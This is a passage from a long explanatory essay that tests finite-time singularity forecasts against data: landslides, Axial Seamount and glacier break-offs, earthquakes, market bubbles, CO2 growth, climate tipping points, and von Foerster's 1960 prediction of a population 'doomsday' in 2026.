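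Two other recent results may give earlier warnings without a fitted singularity:

- Lei and Sornette (2026), in *Universal scaling between precursory duration and event size across mechanically driven geohazards*, find in their 109 events that the warning period gets longer with the volume that fails. This could tell observers how early to start looking.
- *Primary creep encodes time to failure across laboratory and natural systems* (2026) looks at the early phase, when a newly loaded material is still slowing down. The length of this phase is nearly proportional to the total time to rupture, over five orders of magnitude. A relationship that holds over such a wide range can still be off by a large factor for a single slope.

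### Volcanoes and glaciers

Magma pushing up into a volcano cracks the rock above it, and each crack makes the next easier. Ground movement and small earthquakes should therefore accelerate before an eruption, which is why Voight first applied his equation to volcanoes. But the load can change as the supply of magma rises or falls, whereas in a landslide it is constant.

Eruption forecasts at Axial Seamount, an underwater volcano about 500 km off Oregon, have had mixed success. The volcano erupted in 1998, 2011 and 2015. About seven months before the 2015 eruption, researchers forecast it to within a one-year window because the seafloor was rising in a familiar pattern. They did not fit a singularity. Later forecasts with the same technique were unreliable because the rate at which the volcano inflated varied.

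In *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment*, Lei, Sornette and colleagues (2025) describe the first real-time test of LPPLS on a volcano. Between 8 November 2025 and 8 November 2026 they issued 12 sealed forecasts. For each, they published a digital fingerprint, a code that would no longer match if the document changed. They plan to release the forecasts after the next eruption, or at a later date if the forecasts prove wrong.

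The experiment fits the formula to the rise of the seafloor and to the energy released by earthquakes, using at least 210 days of data. It estimates the uncertainty in t_c in three ways:

- **Bootstrap:** the researchers shuffle the errors of the best fit to make 20 artificial data sets and fit each of them again.
- **Quantile regression:** they fit curves through the lower, middle and upper parts of the data instead of only through the centre.
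- **Modified profile likelihood:** they try each possible date, let the other parameters adjust, and keep the dates under which the data remain reasonably probable.

All three methods assume that the LPPLS formula is right, so agreement between them wouldn't show that it is. Twenty artificial data sets are also a small sample, because the most extreme 5% of outcomes is then a single fit.

Sealing the forecasts prevents anyone from changing them after the event, which is a major improvement on fitting old data. The scoring is less strict, because Lei and colleagues intend to develop the criteria for a successful forecast only after they open the documents. This leaves it unclear how they would count a month without a usable date, since they treat a fit with m above 1 as a sign that no singularity is foreseeable. Even a complete success would be evidence from only one eruption.

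Glaciers have provided a clearer success. A hanging glacier sits on a steep slope, and part of it can break off. *Gravity-driven instabilities* (2009) attributes such failures, and landslides, to sliding at the base combined with gradual cracking. *Icequakes coupled with surface displacements for predicting glacier break-off* (2010) studied a glacier on the Weisshorn in Switzerland that broke off in 2005. Before the break, its movement accelerated with log-periodic oscillations, and small quakes in the ice became more frequent.

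In September 2014, researchers applied the method in real time to a glacier on the Grandes Jorasses, on the Italian side of the Mont Blanc massif. Jérome Faillettaz and colleagues later reported that they had predicted the break-off ten days ahead, which gave the authorities time to take safety measures. They had precise surface measurements right up to the break-off. This is good evidence that the method can work, but one success doesn't establish a hit rate or show how often a glacier accelerates without breaking off.

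### Earthquakes

Before some large earthquakes, smaller ones nearby release energy faster and faster. The proposed explanation is that stress builds up across a region and small ruptures link together until a rupture can run along a whole fault.

To look for this, seismologists add up the square roots of the energies of earthquakes, a total called cumulative Benioff strain. An increase of one unit of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy but only 5.6 times as much Benioff strain, so one large earthquake doesn't dominate the total. In 1993, Charles Bufe and David Varnes fitted a power law with a critical time to such totals for the San Francisco Bay region. In 1995, Sornette and Charles Sammis added log-periodic oscillations to a fit of the record before the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California.

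Sornette himself helped undermine that second result. In 2000, he, Yueqiang Huang and Hubert Saleur generated artificial earthquake records with no log-periodic oscillations built in, yet found similar oscillations in them. Adding up a noisy record smooths it, and a smoothed record with an accelerating trend often seems to oscillate this way. They concluded that the Loma Prieta case alone couldn't support the original claim.

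The evidence for the acceleration itself was no stronger. A landslide has visible edges, but a search for accelerating earthquake activity requires choosing an area, a starting date and often a minimum magnitude. In 2008 the seismologists Jeanne Hardebeck, Karen Felzer and Andrew Michael showed that searching for the best choices can make acceleration appear where there is none. By adjusting these choices, they found both acceleration and deceleration before the same large earthquakes in California and Nevada. They also found acceleration in simulated records that contained only ordinary foreshocks and aftershocks.

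Supporters of the method proposed choosing the area from a model of stress on the fault, which would limit the search. Hardebeck and her colleagues tested this too and found no improvement once they removed a bias from earlier tests. Accelerating seismic release has therefore not been shown to predict earthquakes better than chance.

### Market crashes

Log-periodic models of markets assume that traders buy because others are buying, which raises the price and attracts more buyers. As the market becomes less stable, the risk of a crash rises, and prices must rise faster to compensate traders for continuing to hold. In these models, t_c is the most likely date of a crash, but the crash can come earlier, and the bubble can also end without one.

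Johansen and Sornette list about 30 episodes with the expected pattern, including the crashes of 1929 and 1987, the Nasdaq fall of April 2000, and 21 bubbles in Latin American and Asian markets. They picked these episodes because a crash or a severe correction followed. They don't count the times when the pattern appeared and neither followed, so the list can't be used to calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate.

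In 2001 the economist James Feigenbaum criticised the evidence from the 1987 crash. He studied daily changes in the S&P 500 instead of its level, and found that the oscillations weren't statistically significant if he left out the last year before the crash. Sornette and Johansen replied that it makes no sense to test for a singularity after removing the data closest to it. Their reply is a fair defence of the theory, but it also implies that the signal is weak until late in the bubble.

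Johansen and Sornette also fitted a more elaborate version to the Dow Jones index from 1790 to 1999, and five solutions met their requirements. The best put the singularity in 2053, and the second best, with an error only about 0.01% larger, put it in 2046. A third, with an error 0.3% larger, gave 2067. The other two fitted noticeably worse and gave 2007 and 2009. About 2,500 monthly prices were therefore not enough to determine the date to within 20 years.

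The best solution predicted that the Dow would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, and it began 2026 below 50,000. It grew more slowly than the fit implied, and the gap widened with time.

At least one shorter-range forecast has come close. In July 2009, a group that included Sornette warned that Chinese shares were in a bubble that would probably end between 17 and 27 July. The Shanghai index peaked on 4 August and lost over a fifth of its value by the end of the month. Later that year the group began the Financial Bubble Experiment, which used sealed forecasts and became the model for the Axial Seamount experiment. Sealing matters even more in markets, because traders can act on a published forecast and change the outcome.

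### When a forecast can work

The successful cases had dense measurements close to the event. At Preonzo, instruments measured the slope every day, some with an accuracy of 0.01 mm, but the fit became precise only at the end. The population fit used at most 19 points, when the singularity was about 60 years away. But dense data aren't sufficient, as the long Dow record shows.

A known mechanism helps because it limits a forecaster's choices. In a landslide or a hanging glacier, gravity supplies a steady load, the moving mass has clear boundaries, and displacement is the obvious thing to measure. Earthquake forecasters had to choose the area and period themselves, and those choices were enough to create the pattern. Markets have no steady load, and their participants react to the forecast.

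Finding out how often warnings are false requires many comparable events, including slopes, volcanoes and markets that accelerated and then calmed down. Even the 109-event data set falls short on such cases. World population and world output each have only one history, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate for them. A forecaster can still refit the curve as new data arrive and check whether the estimated date changes.

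## Is the climate system heading for a singularity or for tipping points?

Some landslides and glacier break-offs happen close to a fitted critical time. Claims about the whole planet are harder to judge because people often merge three of them: that human pressures grow faster than exponentially, that parts of the climate have thresholds, and that the climate will run away. Each could be true without the others. For example, a slow, steady pressure can push an ice sheet past a threshold, and accelerating emissions can stop before they push any part of the climate past one.

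### The Great Acceleration

In 2004 the Earth scientist Will Steffen and his colleagues published graphs of human activity and its effects on the planet, including fertiliser use, fishing and forest loss. They saw a sharp bend in every curve around the 1950s, and by 2007 researchers were calling this the Great Acceleration. In an update, Steffen and colleagues (2015) concluded that only after the mid-twentieth century had people clearly pushed the Earth system outside its range during the Holocene, the 11,700 years since the last ice age.

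Ron Nielsen, a retired nuclear physicist, fitted simple curves to 23 such series in *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures*. He found no abrupt change around 1950 and argued that the second half of the twentieth century was a "Great Deceleration".

An economy's curve can get steeper while its growth rate falls. At size 10, an economy growing at 5% a year adds 0.5 a year. At size 50, it adds 1.5 a year even if its growth has slowed to 3%. Steffen's graphs show the steepness, but a singularity requires a rising growth rate.

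Nielsen's hyperbolic fit to world economic output reaches infinity in about 1979, but the data began to fall below it around 1950. Output later grew exponentially. If his fit is right, the Great Acceleration began at about the time the world economy stopped growing hyperbolically.

### Carbon dioxide in the air

*Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (Hüsler and Sornette, 2011) compares an exponential curve with one that reaches a finite-time singularity. Both curves can start from a constant background level, since the air contained carbon dioxide before people added any.

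| Data | Singularity date | Growth rate in the exponential fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1954, ice cores | 2304 | 0.66% a year |
| 1959–2009, air samples | 2132 | 1.6% a year |
| 1850–2009, both | 2129 | 2.4% a year |

Within each shorter period the two curves fitted equally well, so Hüsler and Sornette couldn't reject the exponential. Over the whole record they judged the singular curve clearly better. Its squared error was 12% smaller, but the singular curve has four adjustable parameters against three for the exponential, and the record joins two kinds of measurement, which they acknowledged was "not fully warranted". A peer-reviewed version of the analysis followed in *Human population and atmospheric carbon dioxide growth dynamics* (2014).

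Hofmann (2009) had already given a simpler description in *The exponential increase in anthropogenic atmospheric carbon dioxide*, finding that the excess over the pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million (ppm) had doubled about every 35 years since the late 1700s.

The years since 2009 provide a test. Suppose the concentration was 386.5 ppm in 2009 and rising by 2 ppm a year, which is close to the measured values. The fits then imply these levels for 2026:

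| Fit | Implied level in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exponential, 1959–2009 data | 426 ppm |
| Singularity in 2132, 1959–2009 data | 427 ppm |
| Exponential, 1850–2009 data | 428 ppm |
| Hofmann's 35-year doubling | 429 ppm |
| Singularity in 2129, 1850–2009 data | 433 ppm |

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts this year's level at 427.7 ppm. The curve that fit best in 2011 predicted this level worst. The test can't distinguish between the others, because a starting rate of 2.1 ppm a year would raise all four of Hüsler and Sornette's figures by about 2 ppm. The excess over 280 ppm has grown by about 1.9% a year since 2009, a doubling time of 36 years, which is almost exactly Hofmann's figure.

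Even steady exponential growth in atmospheric CO2 harms the climate. In a statistical fit from the University of Cambridge, the concentration reaches 450 ppm between the summers of 2032 and 2035, with no evidence of a slowdown in the data.

Hüsler and Sornette also explained how a singularity in the economy might cause one in carbon dioxide. In their model, population and technology speed up each other's growth, as in the coupled equations for N and A, and better technology also makes production cleaner, to a degree set by an exponent ξ. In their worked example, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air goes to infinity if ξ is below 0.75. Above 0.75 it stays finite, and above 1.5 emissions fall towards zero, even though economic output still has a singularity. The model therefore supports a carbon singularity only if technology cleans up production slowly, and Hüsler and Sornette didn't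 estimate ξ.

### Yakovenko's peak in 2030

Yakovenko compared atmospheric carbon dioxide with population and found a nearly linear relationship from 1700 to 2000, with carbon dioxide rising 17.7 ppm for each additional billion people. Since population was growing hyperbolically, he concluded that carbon dioxide was too.

If the straight-line relation between carbon dioxide concentration and population held, the yearly rise in concentration would be proportional to the yearly rise in population, and a large but stable population would cause no increase. World population now grows by about 70 million a year, which would imply a rise of 1.2 ppm a year. The actual rise has averaged 2.4 ppm a year since 2009. Yakovenko himself finds that the relation fails after 2000, and he attributes the failure to the centuries that carbon dioxide stays in the air. People also kept burning fuel when population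 growth slowed, so I read the line more as a coincidence of two accelerating curves than as a law.

For the future he fits a different curve, which is hyperbolic at first and then levels off:

CO2 = 260 + 116·arccot((2030 − t)/40)

The yearly rise in CO2 concentration peaks at 2.9 ppm in 2030 and falls to half that by 2070. Yakovenko describes this as a peak in annual emissions, but the two peaks coincide only if oceans and plants absorb a constant share of emissions.

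The date is also an assumption, since Yakovenko set it to 2030 to match the singularity date from his population fit. He chose a curve that levels off as an "optimistic assumption". Any fit of this form would have produced a peak in 2030, so the good match with past data is little evidence for the date.

The Global Carbon Project expects fossil CO2 emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. But it expects total emissions, which include deforestation and other land-use change, to rise from 42.8 billion tonnes to a record 43.3 billion. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives an uncertainty range of −1.5% to +0.6% for the change in fossil emissions, so they could rise instead. It attributes the whole increase in the total to land use, mainly peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia during a strong El Niño.

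The longer trend fits Yakovenko better. Total emissions grew by 1.7% a year in the decade before 2016 and by 0.3% a year in the decade since. His curve implies about 1.9% and 1.1% for the same periods, so emissions have flattened sooner than he predicted.

Flattening emissions have not necessarily peaked, though. Fossil emissions also dipped in 1974, 1981, 1992, 1998 and 2009, and according to Financial Express' *Global CO2 emissions to drop 0.4% this year* (2026) they resumed their rise each time. This year, the Iran war and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut oil use. In We Demain's *Émissions de CO₂* (2026), Pierre Friedlingstein, who leads the carbon budget, attributes about half of the dip to the war. The climate scientist Corinne Le Quéré expects a rebound when the oil tensions end, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026).

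Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. We Demain projects that this share will be 64% to 79% by 2028, even if deployment speeds up. Fossil emissions keep growing while the share is below 100%, so a peak in 2030 would require faster change than projected. A 2030 peak remains possible, but nobody can confirm it until several years afterward.

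None of these figures looks like growth towards infinity. Fossil emissions have grown by 0.9% a year over the past decade, more slowly than the world economy.

### A tipping point is a jump between finite states

A tipping element is a large part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet or an ocean current, that can pass a threshold beyond which its own feedbacks drive it to another state. The simplest kind of tipping is the fold described earlier, in which a resting point disappears.

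The Atlantic overturning circulation is a good example. Warm, salty water flows north near the surface, cools, becomes dense and sinks, then returns south at depth. Rain and meltwater make the northern water fresher and lighter, which weakens the sinking. A weaker current brings less salt, so the north becomes fresher still.

The oceanographer Henry Stommel reduced this feedback to two boxes of water in 1961. In a simplified version, S is the amount by which the north is fresher than the south, in units where S = 1 exactly cancels the effect of the cold. The strength of the current is 1 − S, and F is the supply of fresh water:

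dS/dt = F − |1 − S|·S

With F = 0.2, the current settles at 0.72 of its full strength. It weakens to 0.5 as F rises to 0.25, and no northward current can last at higher values of F. Substituting x = S − 0.5 and m = F − 0.25 turns the equation into dx/dt = m + x², the fold equation whose solutions can blow up.

Here it never gets the chance. At x = 0.5 the current stops and reverses, the absolute value changes the sign of the squared term, and the equation becomes:

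dx/dt = m + 0.5 − x²

Now x settles near 0.71, with a weak reversed current of about −0.21. If F jumps to 0.26 when x = 0, the current reverses after 13.7 units of time, while under the fold equation alone x would reach infinity after 15.7. The critical time is a fair estimate of when the change happens, but it doesn't describe the state that follows. In this model the old current doesn't return when F drops back below 0.25, because the reversed state persists for any F above zero.

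Real thresholds are much less certain. In 2022 David Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed the evidence and estimated that the overturning would collapse at about 4°C of global warming, with a range of 1.4°C to 8°C. In 2024 René van Westen and colleagues made the circulation collapse in a full climate model by adding fresh water very slowly, but they needed about half a million cubic metres a second, roughly 60 times Greenland's current net ice loss. A 2025 study of 34 climate models, led by Jonathan Baker, found that a weakened overturning persisted even under extreme greenhouse warming or extreme inputs of fresh water, because winds over the Southern Ocean keep drawing deep water up.

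A system near a fold recovers slowly from disturbances, so its fluctuations become larger and last longer. Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen found this pattern in North Atlantic surface temperatures, fitted a fold to it, and in 2023 forecast that the Atlantic overturning circulation would collapse between 2025 and 2095. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the method to other temperature data sets and got dates from 2050 to 8065. Singularity dates estimated far from the event have the same problem. The collapse dates are also uncertain because surface temperature is only an indirect measure of the current.

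Even if a threshold estimate is correct, crossing it need not cause a sudden change. Armstrong McKay's group put Greenland's threshold at about 1.5°C, with a range of 0.8°C to 3°C, but estimated that losing the ice would take between 1,000 and 15,000 years. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes abruptness, criticality and irreversibility, which are often merged under the phrase "tipping point". Melting ice changes abruptly but can freeze again, and a metal that becomes magnetic as it cools passes a critical point without a jump in its magnetisation. Evidence of an abrupt change therefore doesn't establish a critical threshold, and neither establishes that the change is irreversible.

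### Rothman's carbon threshold

Daniel Rothman, a geophysicist at MIT, has looked for a threshold in the carbon cycle as a whole. In 2017 he analysed 31 disturbances of the past 542 million years, identified from changes in carbon isotopes in rocks. Most stayed below a certain rate of change, but most of those associated with the great mass extinctions exceeded it.

He argued that for disturbances shorter than about 10,000 years, the total amount of carbon added matters rather than the rate. He put the modern threshold at about 310 billion tonnes of carbon added to the oceans, plus or minus 50%. At the present rate of about 3 billion tonnes a year, the oceans would take about a century to absorb that much, with a range of 50 to 155 years.

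In 2019 he proposed that once carbon dioxide acidifies seawater beyond a threshold, the ocean's own chemistry amplifies the change. The disruption then grows to a size that depends more on the carbon cycle than on the initial push, and the ocean returns to its original state over tens of thousands of years. This system never loses its resting point, unlike the Atlantic circulation in Stommel's model.

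Rothman's calculation doesn't assume any law of human growth. It represents human activity as an amount of carbon absorbed over a limited time, taken from standard emissions scenarios, so hyperbolic emissions would only mean reaching the threshold sooner. Its weakness is that it extrapolates from geological events that lasted thousands of years or more, none of which tests the effect of a pulse lasting a century or two.

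### The Anthropocene equation

In 2017 Owen Gaffney and Will Steffen proposed an equation for the present era:

dE/dt = f(H)

The Earth system E now changes at a rate that depends on human activity H, dE/dt = f(H), because astronomical and geological forces act too slowly to matter by comparison. The equation leaves f unspecified, so it ranks causes but can't be used by itself to make predictions.

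The physicists Orfeu Bertolami and Frederico Francisco gave it more content in 2018. They borrowed the Landau–Ginzburg theory of phase transitions, in which a system behaves like a ball in a landscape of valleys. In a simple version, the height of the landscape is:

V = aψ² + bψ⁴ − Hψ

Here ψ is the departure of temperature from its Holocene average, b is positive, and human activity H tilts the landscape towards warmth. If a is negative there are two valleys, and a large enough H removes the cooler one. The ball then rolls into the warmer valley and stops. For very large H the bottom of that valley lies near ψ = (H/4b)^(1/3), so an eightfold increase in H only doubles the warming. Temperature therefore stays finite in this model unless H becomes infinite.

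The results depend on what one assumes about H. Bertolami and Elísio (2025), in *Towards a theory of coupled sociopolitical events-planetary boundaries*, describe H as the sum of human effects on nine "planetary boundaries", such as climate, biodiversity and fresh water, plus terms for their interactions. In earlier work, Bertolami and Francisco assumed that H grows linearly and found that the Earth always ends in a "Hothouse" state, wherever it starts. That conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, because an ever-increasing tilt eventually removes every cooler valley. When Bertolami and colleagues later replaced linear growth with a discrete logistic rule, they got branching and chaotic paths.

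Bertolami and Elísio add social crises such as wars and pandemics, which affect and are affected by the planetary boundaries. They show that an exponentially growing crisis causes an exponential "runaway" of the boundaries. This runaway isn't a singularity, because their coupled equations are linear and neither side can grow faster than exponentially, however strong the coupling. The model also can't serve as a forecast, because they set the initial strength of each crisis on an arbitrary scale from 0 to 5.

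### What bounds warming

Each doubling of carbon dioxide in the air adds about the same amount of heating, 3.9 watts per square metre, so exponential growth in the concentration produces only a straight-line increase in heating. If the concentration followed the example y = 100/(100 − t), it would be 100 times higher after 99 years, but the added heating would be only 6.6 times that from a single doubling. The supply of carbon is also finite. Fossil fuels contain something like 5,000 billion tonnes, and if all of it went into the air and stayed there, the concentration would double about three times.

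The Earth also sheds more heat as it warms. For a constant heating R, a simple energy balance is:

c·dT/dt = R − λT

T is the warming, c is the heat capacity (mostly that of the ocean), and λ is the additional heat lost to space per degree. Warming stops when T reaches R/λ. If nothing else changed, λ would be about 3.2 watts per square metre per degree, and doubled carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.2°C. But more water vapour, changes in clouds and the loss of reflective ice and snow reduce λ to about 1.2, according to the 2021 assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. That raises the warming to 3.4°C, close to the panel's overall best estimate of 3°C.

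These positive feedbacks nearly triple the warming, but they don't cause a blow-up as long as λ stays above zero, so a positive feedback by itself isn't evidence of a singularity.

The extreme case is a runaway greenhouse, in which λ does fall to zero. A warmer atmosphere holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and eventually the vapour is so thick that further surface warming no longer increases the heat escaping to space. In 2013 Colin Goldblatt and colleagues calculated that the escaping heat reaches this limit at about 282 watts per square metre. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, so it is below the limit. It would reach the limit if it reflected about 17% of incoming sunlight instead of the present 29%. Goldblatt's group concluded that greenhouse gases could trigger a runaway in theory, but that human emissions are probably too small to do so.

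Even in a runaway greenhouse, the temperature would eventually level off. The oceans would evaporate and the surface would heat up to roughly 1,500 kelvin, hot enough to glow at wavelengths that pass through steam, which would let the heat escape again.

### Which Earth data show finite-time behaviour?

Global temperature shows no sign of approaching a singularity. The world warmed by about 0.2°C a decade from the 1970s and by about 0.27°C a decade between 2015 and 2024. This acceleration has ordinary causes, including record greenhouse gas emissions and a decline in the sulphur pollution that reflects sunlight. Two rates are also far too few to distinguish a hyperbola from a gentle curve.

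Among the global records, the carbon dioxide series from 1850 to 2009 came closest to fitting a finite-time singularity, but by 2026 the fitted curve was already about 5 ppm too high. The only convincing cases are individual slopes and hanging glaciers, which are much smaller systems.

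## Did world population grow toward a singularity in 2026?

Until the early 1990s, world population stayed close to a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2026, even though the population's growth rate had stopped rising within a few years of the 1960 paper. After that, the population fell further and further below the curve. On Friday 13 November 2026, about 8.3 billion people were alive, and the population was growing by a little over 0.8% a year.

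### The argument from cooperation

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, wrote the paper with his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They started with a population that grows exponentially because every member has the same fertility and lifespan.

Biologists usually prefer the logistic curve for population growth, since it fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted it for species that can't communicate well, but argued that people communicate and form coalitions, until in the limit humanity acts as a single player in a game against nature. In their account, a larger population makes a stronger coalition, which reduces dangers and improves living conditions. The growth rate therefore rises with the population N, and the paper writes the scale exponent B as 1/k. The paper calls this dependence "weak", but its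 fit gave 1/k = 1.01, which makes the growth rate nearly proportional to N.

The paper gives no separate evidence that cooperation caused the acceleration. Anything that raised the growth rate in step with population size would produce the same curve, including the better medicine, hygiene and food supply that Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) credits for keeping more children alive.

### The fit

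The data were 24 estimates of world population, spread over about 100 generations from the time of Christ to the 1950s. Von Foerster and his students chose world totals to reduce the effect of migration and local disasters. They also threw out estimates that seemed to copy one another. Least squares then gave:

- t_c = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11

The full formula is N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99, with a typical error of about 7%. The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, which matches von Foerster's birthday by coincidence, but the uncertainty of five and a half years makes the month meaningless.

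The paper wrongly gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the time left before the singularity, but its own expression, 1 − 2^(−1/k), comes to 0.50. The corrected figure implies that the 1960 population would double in 34 years, not 30. It actually took about 38 years.

The paper also claims that, with the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, while forecasters in 1960 could do it to within about 10. Most of this improvement comes from the date getting closer. The errors for Charlemagne and Elizabeth are each about a quarter of the time remaining until the predicted date, and those for Napoleon and the 1960 forecasters are each about a seventh. The claim is also circular, because "doomsday" here is the date that the 1960 fit produced, and nothing had happened yet that could show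 whether Charlemagne would have been right.

Von Foerster and his students were confident partly because they had to extend the curve by only 4% of the period it covered. But the population on the curve doubles infinitely many times within that short extension.

They also ran the formula backward for fun. It gives 200,000 people a million years ago and a first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. Even for the year 1, it gives only about 95 million people, while most modern estimates lie between 170 and 300 million.

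### Squeezed, not starved

In 1960 pessimists expected food to run out and optimists expected technology to keep up. The paper agrees with the optimists about food. It takes the fact that population had stayed near the curve through several technological revolutions as evidence that people had always found the technology they needed, and it expects this to continue for at least three more generations. It therefore concludes that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death."

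The formula gives a population of 205 billion at the start of 2026, and reaches one person per square metre of land only about 11 hours before the singularity.

The proposed remedy was a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would keep the population constant, with the exact level being less important. Because nobody wanted shorter lives, the control had to act on births. This meant cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or slightly more than two children per family. The paper lists measures that had already been suggested, including legislation, heavy taxes on families with more than two children and the loss of tax deductions. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster considered such taxes comparatively painless. It also reported that he didn't expect an infinite population and was using the equation to draw attention to the problem.

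The birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). The population is still growing because the death rate has also roughly halved. The 1960 paper's target of halving the birth rate would have balanced births against deaths at that year's rate, and the paper noted that balancing them would get harder as people lived longer.

### The letters and the follow-ups

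In March 1961, *Science* printed letters from six critics, including the mathematician Marvin Shinbrot, and von Foerster and colleagues replied in the same issue. A letter from the demographer Ansley Coale followed in June and drew another reply. Head Topics' *Heinz von Foerster 2026 Doomsday Prediction Global Population Growth* (2026) says that critics called the work ridiculous and absurd, and that the replies defended the mathematics and conceded nothing.

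Critics argued that the model ignored practical limits on how fast people can multiply, as IBTimes UK reports. This was the strongest objection, and a rough calculation shows why. The highest national birth rates are around 50 per thousand people a year, so a population with no deaths would grow by about 5% a year. The formula's growth rate, 0.99 divided by the years left, passes 5% in 2007. The formula therefore had to fail at least 19 years before its predicted date, whatever happened to food, technology or cooperation.

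In 1962 von Foerster and his students published a further note, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". The distinction matters for judging the 1960 paper. Its subtitle gives an infinite population only if growth continues as it had for two millennia, and a conditional statement of that kind can't turn out false. But the paper also made a forecast, claiming to predict doomsday to within about ten years.

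The dispute lasted for decades. In *Papers on World Population*, Stuart Umpleby, a cyberneticist at George Washington University, lists a 1975 letter to *Science* by the mathematician James Serrin, "Is Doomsday on Target?", and his own 1987 letter, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". On today's UN estimates, population was ahead of the formula by about 12% in 1975 and 7% in 1987. The formula reaches 5 billion only in late 1989, while the UN marked the arrival of the five-billionth person in July 1987. By 1990 Umpleby was describing the quarrel between natural scientists and demographers as a scientific revolution.

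*Binary Population Growth Processes* (Fowler, 1983), a physicist's study, develops a theory in which population grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size, which is the 1960 law with k = 1. Head Topics also reports two uses outside science. In 1963, a chemical industry witness defended pesticides to a Canadian parliamentary committee by citing the population explosion. In a 1971 abortion case before the US Supreme Court, the equation served as evidence that the government had no compelling reason to favour more births.

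### The score

The table compares the formula with the UN's 2024 estimates and projections, in billions, at the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula | UN | Formula's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | −7% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | −11% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | −4% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | +14% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | +60% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 3.6 times too high |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 | 58 times too high |

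The formula and the population estimates cross in about 1994, almost exactly halfway between the paper's publication and the date it predicted. This explains why accounts of the halfway point disagree. In a 2010 talk, *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms had population ahead of schedule in 1994. The historian Alan MacEachern has it falling behind from around 1993, according to UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster*. The curves then differed by about 1%, less than the uncertainty in the population count.

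The growth rate showed much earlier that population was departing from the formula. It peaked at over 2% a year in the early 1960s, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen pointed out when the predicted date arrived, and by the mid-1970s it had dropped below the formula's rate. Population had therefore stopped gaining on the curve at about the time Serrin asked whether doomsday was on target, but the lead it had built up during the 1960s took another two decades to disappear. Population was "ahead of schedule" in 1987 because some of that lead remained, and people who watched only the total could easily take this as support for the formula.

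MacEachern also says that the formula did better than most demographers in the 1970s and 1980s. That may be so, but its figure for 2000 was off by 14%. The UN's 1958 projection for 2000, made two years before the paper, was 6.3 billion, within about 2% of the actual figure.

Moving the singularity a few years later would not make the formula match the real population. The fit gave the date an uncertainty of 5.5 years, and the paper gave a margin of about ten. With the date ten years later and the other constants unchanged, the formula would still give 18 billion people in November 2026, more than twice the real number. A much later date needs a different curve. The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* suggests that a singularity around 2100 with k = 1.17 also fits reasonably well. It may look that way on a graph covering two thousand years, but a curve of this kind that passes through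 3.0 billion in 1960 gives only 6.3 billion today, which is too low.

Several news reports on the anniversary, including one by UA.News, called the formula exponential, but an exponential would have predicted the population far better. Between 1960 and 2026 the population grew by an average of 1.5% a year, which is the rate that the formula gives for 1960. The match is partly luck, since the actual rate rose above 2% and then fell below 1%, but the formula's main error was that its growth rate kept rising.

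### A hyperbola only since 1700

Yakovenko refitted the record in 2025, with population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023, and got nearly the same singularity date. He found that a single hyperbola doesn't describe all of it. In symbols, his logistic equation with a plus sign is:

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

From 10,000 to 3000 BCE the squared term hardly matters, and population grows by about 0.036% a year. The squared term then takes over, but so slowly that the curve wouldn't become infinite until 3130. Growth changes pace around 1700, when the constant C drops to about a quarter of its former value and the date of the singularity moves from 3130 to 2030.

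The abstract of Yakovenko's paper gives the early growth time T as 2,080 years, but the text gives 2,800, which is correct. T multiplied by his population scale of 0.39 billion should equal C, and only 2,800 satisfies this. That value also gives about 3.6 million people in 10,000 BCE, reasonably near the estimate of 4.5 million, while 2,080 would give 0.7 million.

The evidence for a change around 1700 depends on how much one trusts the early population estimates. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, but the date is too early for that to be the whole explanation. In the eighteenth century, few people outside Britain burned much coal, yet China's population roughly doubled.

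To avoid the infinity, Yakovenko adds a cut-off, which bends the falling line of 1/N back up just before it reaches zero in 2030:

1/N = √((t_s − t)² + τ²)/C

Here t_s is the singularity date and τ sets how early the curve starts to bend away from a hyperbola. Far from t_s the formula is hyperbolic, and at t_s the population peaks at C/τ. His fit gives τ = 32 years and a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030. He argues that growth can't keep accelerating once its characteristic time is as short as a human life, and notes that 2τ, or 64 years, is about that long.

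The curve fits total population from 1700 to 2023 fairly well, but not the growth rate. The formula's growth rate peaks at 1/(2τ), about 1.6% a year, in 1998. The actual rate had passed 2% some 35 years earlier and was already falling by 1998. A lifetime doesn't limit growth either, since several countries have grown by more than 3% a year for decades, a growth time of about 33 years.

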